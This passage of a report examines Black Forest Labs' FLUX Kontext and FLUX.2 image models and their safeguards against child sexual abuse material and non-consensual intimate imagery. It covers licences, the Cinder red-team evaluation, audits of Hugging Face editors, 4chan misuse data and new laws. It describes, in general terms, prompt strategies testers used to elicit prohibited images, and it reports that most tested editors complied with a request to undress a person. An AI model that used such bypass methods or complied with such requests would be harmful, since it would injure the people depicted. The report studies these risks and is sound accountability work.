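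The word "known" limits the random checks. BFL knows its commercial customers and can collect contact details from people who download [dev] from its own Hugging Face page. It has no such record of people who use Unsloth's copy, which Unsloth posted specifically so that they could avoid that step. Someone planning to make illegal pictures would have an obvious reason to choose a copy like this. Random checks would be worthwhile if they persuaded careless businesses to install filters, which they might, but they are unlikely to reach a deliberate abuser.

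On its hosted service, BFL monitors use and may ban developers who "intentionally and repeatedly" break its rules. That threshold seems high for non-consensual intimate imagery, since one picture can do serious damage, but the *Developer Terms* also let BFL remove prohibited uploads and outputs and give data about a user to law enforcement. Businesses that build apps on the service must cut off their own users if they learn of a violation. BFL runs filters, but under the terms it has no obligation to screen content in advance.

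A banned user can still switch to [dev] and carry on with fewer checks than before, although it may produce worse results than [pro].

BFL set up a dedicated email address for safety reports from outside the company. It also says it maintains a "reporting relationship" with the Internet Watch Foundation and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives reports of suspected child sexual abuse online. BFL may be able to connect a reported picture from the hosted service to an account and help investigators. If the picture came from a local copy of [dev], BFL has no account to look up, and the file may contain nothing that identifies the model.

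## Later evidence: the FLUX.2 tests and outside audits of open image editors

BFL used most of the Kontext measures again for its next open models. In February 2026 it published comparative figures of a kind it had not given for Kontext. Outside researchers studied how people were using open image models in general. None of this evidence is a confirmed test of Kontext [dev], so it bears on the June 2025 release only indirectly.

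### What BFL changed after Kontext

FLUX.1 Krea [dev] is a text-to-image model that BFL developed with the company Krea. The risk section of its card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, is close to Kontext's. Users again have to run filters or review pictures by hand, and BFL may again check known deployers at random. Outside testers used only text prompts, which fits a model that takes no uploads. The card describes the tests of the proposed release versions as internal, whereas an outside evaluator ran those tests for Kontext.

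BFL made larger changes for FLUX.2 [dev], a 32-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images. Unsloth's *FLUX.2 [dev]*, an unmodified copy of the model, reproduces its model card.

| | Kontext [dev] | Krea [dev] | FLUX.2 [dev] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data checked for known CSAM | Post-training | Post-training | Pre-training |
| Inputs in outside tests | Text, or one image with text | Text | Text, or one or more images with text |
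| Final test before release | Outside evaluator | Internal | Outside evaluator |
| Prompts in final test | Not stated | Not stated | About 2,800 |
| Stated result | "Very high resilience" | "Very high resilience" | "High resilience" |

BFL described checking the pre-training data for FLUX.2, which it had not done for Kontext. The tests with several uploads were necessary because FLUX.2 can combine pictures, so a user could put two people who have never met into one scene. The missing "very" in the last row may only be a change of wording. Without failure rates, readers can't tell whether FLUX.2 [dev] did worse than Kontext or faced harder tests.

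The filters in the FLUX.2 repository check inputs as well as outputs, while Kontext's sample code checked only the finished picture. BFL also added an example of a watermark embedded in the pixels. Unlike signed metadata, this watermark can survive an upload to a website, but someone running the code at home can leave it out. The card also mentions takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse BFL's models, but not how many BFL has sent or how many succeeded.

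### The Cinder evaluation

The February figures cover five open FLUX.2 models, which are [dev] and four smaller [klein] models. Black Forest Labs hired an outside company, Cinder, to try to make early, intermediate and final checkpoints produce CSAM and NCII. Cinder ran the same evaluation on leading open models from other developers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

The testers used about 3,800 prompts. In some, they asked directly for prohibited content. In others, they put the request in an innocent context, worded it indirectly or asked for harmless elements that would together form a prohibited picture. With uploaded photographs, they asked for edits that would undress people, make them look younger or combine several people.

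Human labellers then classified the results. For NCII, they considered whether the picture showed someone undressed and whether that person was still identifiable. For CSAM, they considered age, nudity and other sexual or abusive features. They also recorded how a model avoided a request, for example by ignoring it or cropping the picture. These records helped BFL improve its fine-tuning.

BFL reports that its models had over 10 times fewer vulnerabilities than other popular open models. Its post-training measures reduced vulnerabilities by 77 to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints. If 1,000 prompts to an early checkpoint produced 100 outputs that testers class as prohibited, the same number of prompts to the final version would produce between 2 and 23. At those rates, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have an 18 to 90% chance of getting at least one prohibited output.

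This is much better evidence than the Kontext card contains. The tester is named, and a tenfold difference rules out the possibility that BFL's models were only slightly safer than their rivals. The reduction between checkpoints also suggests that fine-tuning still had much to fix after data filtering, which fits the experiments by Friedrich and colleagues.

BFL commissioned the tests, published the results itself and gave only relative failure rates. Its chart compares every model with the most vulnerable one, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. A model with a tenth of Hunyuan's failure rate would fail on 5% of prompts if Hunyuan failed on half of them, but on only 0.2% if Hunyuan failed on 2%. BFL doesn't say whether each model received all 3,800 prompts, and models that handle only text or only uploads faced only the matching part of the test.

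The [klein] models had the fewest vulnerabilities, which is encouraging because BFL expects people to run them on their own computers more widely than its larger models. Better safeguards may explain the result, but the models may also be worse at preserving faces, since the labellers considered whether a person was still identifiable.

BFL acknowledges that the evaluation could not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning or LoRAs. It expects that bypassing its safeguards will take more expertise, data and computing power than with other models, but gives no measurements to support this. That is a serious gap for an open model, because Cinder tested only the unmodified files.

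BFL does not say that Cinder tested Kontext, and the FLUX.2 figures cannot replace Kontext's missing ones, because the models are different networks and BFL extended its data filtering between the two. BFL describes its safety fine-tuning in almost the same words for both models, so the FLUX.2 results make it more likely that the fine-tuning of Kontext had some effect, but they do not show how large it was.

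### The [klein] models without a filter duty

BFL released FLUX.2 [dev] and the two larger [klein] models under a non-commercial licence. It released the two smaller models, [klein] 4B and its base version, under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them, even commercially, as long as they keep certain notices. Apache 2.0 does not ban specific uses or require users to run a filter.

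The duty to filter pictures or review them by hand comes from BFL's own licence, so it does not apply to [klein] 4B, which is released under Apache 2.0. A business could offer the model online without any filter and not breach any agreement with BFL, though laws against abusive images would still apply. Apache 2.0 is also irrevocable, so BFL cannot add the duty later for copies it has already released.

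BFL says it uses licences with filter requirements for its "most capable" open models, so the exception for the smallest ones appears deliberate. The exception is reasonable if those models are the hardest to misuse. But it makes safety depend more on the safeguards built into the weights, and Cinder did not test how well those work after a model is modified.

### An audit of image editors on Hugging Face

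BFL says that standard moderation in deployment can remove nearly all the remaining vulnerabilities. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined how often such moderation exists on Hugging Face Spaces, which are web pages where people can run a model without installing anything.

A letter to Hugging Face from Senator Margaret Hassan, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), describes a review of nearly 500 Spaces. The review collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task on 25 June 2026, then used a language model to read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking outputs, and none checked prompts or uploads. The language model may have misread some of the code, and it could not have seen a filter that ran only on another company's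 server, but it would have had to miss a great many filters for moderation to be common.

The figures do not show how many of these Spaces used FLUX models, so they do not measure compliance with BFL's terms. But they do suggest that BFL should not assume deployers will add filters. BFL could easily check whether some of them do, because anyone can read the code of a public Space.

The researchers then tested the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. They used an AI-generated picture of a woman and one undisguised request to make her topless. Seven of the nine models complied. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

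Bouchaud and Semenzin do not name the nine models in their text, so a reader cannot tell whether any was a FLUX model or, if so, whether it complied. The test used only one prompt, so it shows these models were easy to misuse but does not give failure rates to compare with Cinder's.

To find out what users wanted, the researchers put their own image-editing Spaces online for a week. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. An AI model classified these, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The model classed 73% as sexual. Of these, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. Roughly 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) concerned a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable public figure, although the researchers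 could not tell how many of the other people were real.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise the Spaces as sexual, but this is not convincing. To protect users' privacy, they did not record accounts or IP addresses, so a few people could have sent many of the requests, perhaps rewording them after each error message. People who want ordinary edits may also prefer better-known tools. The figure describes demand on a few unfamiliar Spaces, not on Hugging Face as a whole, but it shows that people look for this use even when it isn't advertised.

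Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked the company to explain these limits by 20 August 2026. Bouchaud disagreed with the company's position, criticising the lack of any platform-level safeguard and saying that most developers choose not to add their own (Europa Press, *Hugging Face apenas frena los 'deepfakes' que desnudan a mujeres y menores*, 2026).

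In August, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) described a prototype that tests the Spaces themselves. It checks whether the output contains sexual content and whether the face still matches the uploaded one, since a nude picture of an invented person is not NCII. Bouchaud and Faddoul say the prototype found several Spaces that could undress people. They argue that most Spaces would allow such testing, because 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces at the time used Gradio, a framework that other software can operate.

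The prototype finds risky Spaces so that Hugging Face can act on them. It does not filter everybody's traffic, so it does not disprove the company's claim about such filtering. It can miss sexualised pictures in which the person stays dressed, and celebrity deepfakes made without an uploaded photograph. The note gives no error rates.

### The models behind abusive pictures on 4chan

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined finished images and videos, whereas the Hugging Face experiment recorded requests. The study used posts archived between 27 January and 8 March 2026 from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask others to make sexual images. It identified 24,105 AI-made sexual items, 15,902 of them images and the rest videos. About 56% depicted people who were not celebrities. That share is approximate because the classifier that separated the two groups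 was right on 88% of a small test set.

The study used a commercial detector to estimate which model had produced each image. The detector attributed 42.4% of fully generated scenes to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3%, or about 2,100 images, to Flux. Flux was the base of 29.5% of the 4,216 fine-tuned models that users shared, although many of those were not explicitly sexual. The study does not separate Kontext from other Flux models.

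The study is least informative about the kind of picture that an editor like Kontext would make. The researchers found 2,363 images in which someone had altered only the clothing in a real photograph. They did not attribute these to any model, because detectors often mistake such pictures for real ones, so it is unknown how many, if any, came from Kontext.

In the study, nearly all the sexual fine-tuned models that users shared were on a single archive site. Of the models shared there, 63% had disappeared from their original platform at least once but were still available through other links. BFL expects better moderation on Hugging Face and Civitai to help limit the spread of harmful add-ons. Removal makes an add-on harder to find, but this evidence suggests that the add-on often remains available elsewhere.

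### The argument over open release

BFL calls open research and development the "bedrock for competition, innovation, and security in AI". It argues that shared models let developers anywhere build new tools, and describes itself as the only European or American lab that releases leading open image models, in competition with China's largest technology companies. In its model cards, BFL also says it publishes weights to support outside research. Some of the evidence about these risks depends on open models. Friedrich and colleagues could compare 17 image generators because the weights were available, and Bouchaud and Semenzin used an open-weight model to classify the requests they received.

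To judge how much risk its own release would add, BFL also asked Cinder to test rival models. If people can already download a model that fails ten times as often, withholding FLUX.2 may do little to protect anyone. This is BFL's strongest argument, but Cinder compared unmodified models, while many abusers use modified ones. Each failure can also do more harm if a better editor makes more convincing pictures.

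Cui and colleagues object that once a model is openly released, no single organisation can prevent or monitor its misuse. They point to Wan, the open model behind 66.5% of the videos in their study. Its developers reported filtering inappropriate content from the training data, but people can still fine-tune it to make sexual videos. Cui and colleagues want stronger safeguards in open models, though they do not ask developers to stop publishing weights. They also want platforms to coordinate and to concentrate on preventing harmful models from appearing.

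BFL argues that its safeguards at least raise the skill needed to misuse a model. The 4chan study gives a reason to doubt how much this helps. People who request pictures there generally lack the skill to make them, so they ask a small group of active producers, the busiest of whom made 780 items. A safeguard that stops most users but not these producers would prevent less of this abuse than one might expect from the number of people it stops.

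Responsibility is also hard to assign. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) notes that the platform, the model's publisher, the app's developer and the company running the computation may all be different parties. BFL's licence makes whoever runs the model responsible for filtering, Bouchaud wants the platform to act, and the European Union has now placed legal duties on companies that put such systems on the market.

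### Bans on nudification tools

An EU ban on AI systems that make NCII or CSAM took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The new text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), requires the depicted person's explicit consent for realistic intimate images. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

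The ban covers more than apps that advertise undressing. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), providers may not place AI systems on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material. A company that offers an unfiltered editor based on [klein] 4B could therefore break the law even though it complies with Apache 2.0. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover banned practices.

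The ban's effect on BFL is less clear when the company publishes only weights, because the AI Act distinguishes a model from a complete AI system. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027. The Act's exemption for personal use may also mean that the ban does not cover someone who edits a classmate's photograph at home.

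A grace period in the AI Act's marking duty ended the same day for providers whose systems were on the EU market before 2 August 2026. This deadline applies to editing services that were already using Kontext before 2 August.

Creating or sharing non-consensual sexual images is illegal in the United Kingdom. Parliament had also passed a ban on distributing nudification tools, but it was awaiting implementation in June 2026, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. The United States had no explicit ban on distributing these tools at that time, although some states prohibit creating the images.

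The Take It Down Act of 2025, the main US federal law on NCII, makes it a crime to publish such images, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. That duty was in force by July 2026 (Vaswani, 2026, *Most Hugging Face Image Editors Can Create Deepfake Nudes, Report Finds*). The Act does not require developers to build safeguards into their models, and the removal duty helps a victim only after someone has posted the image and the victim has found it.
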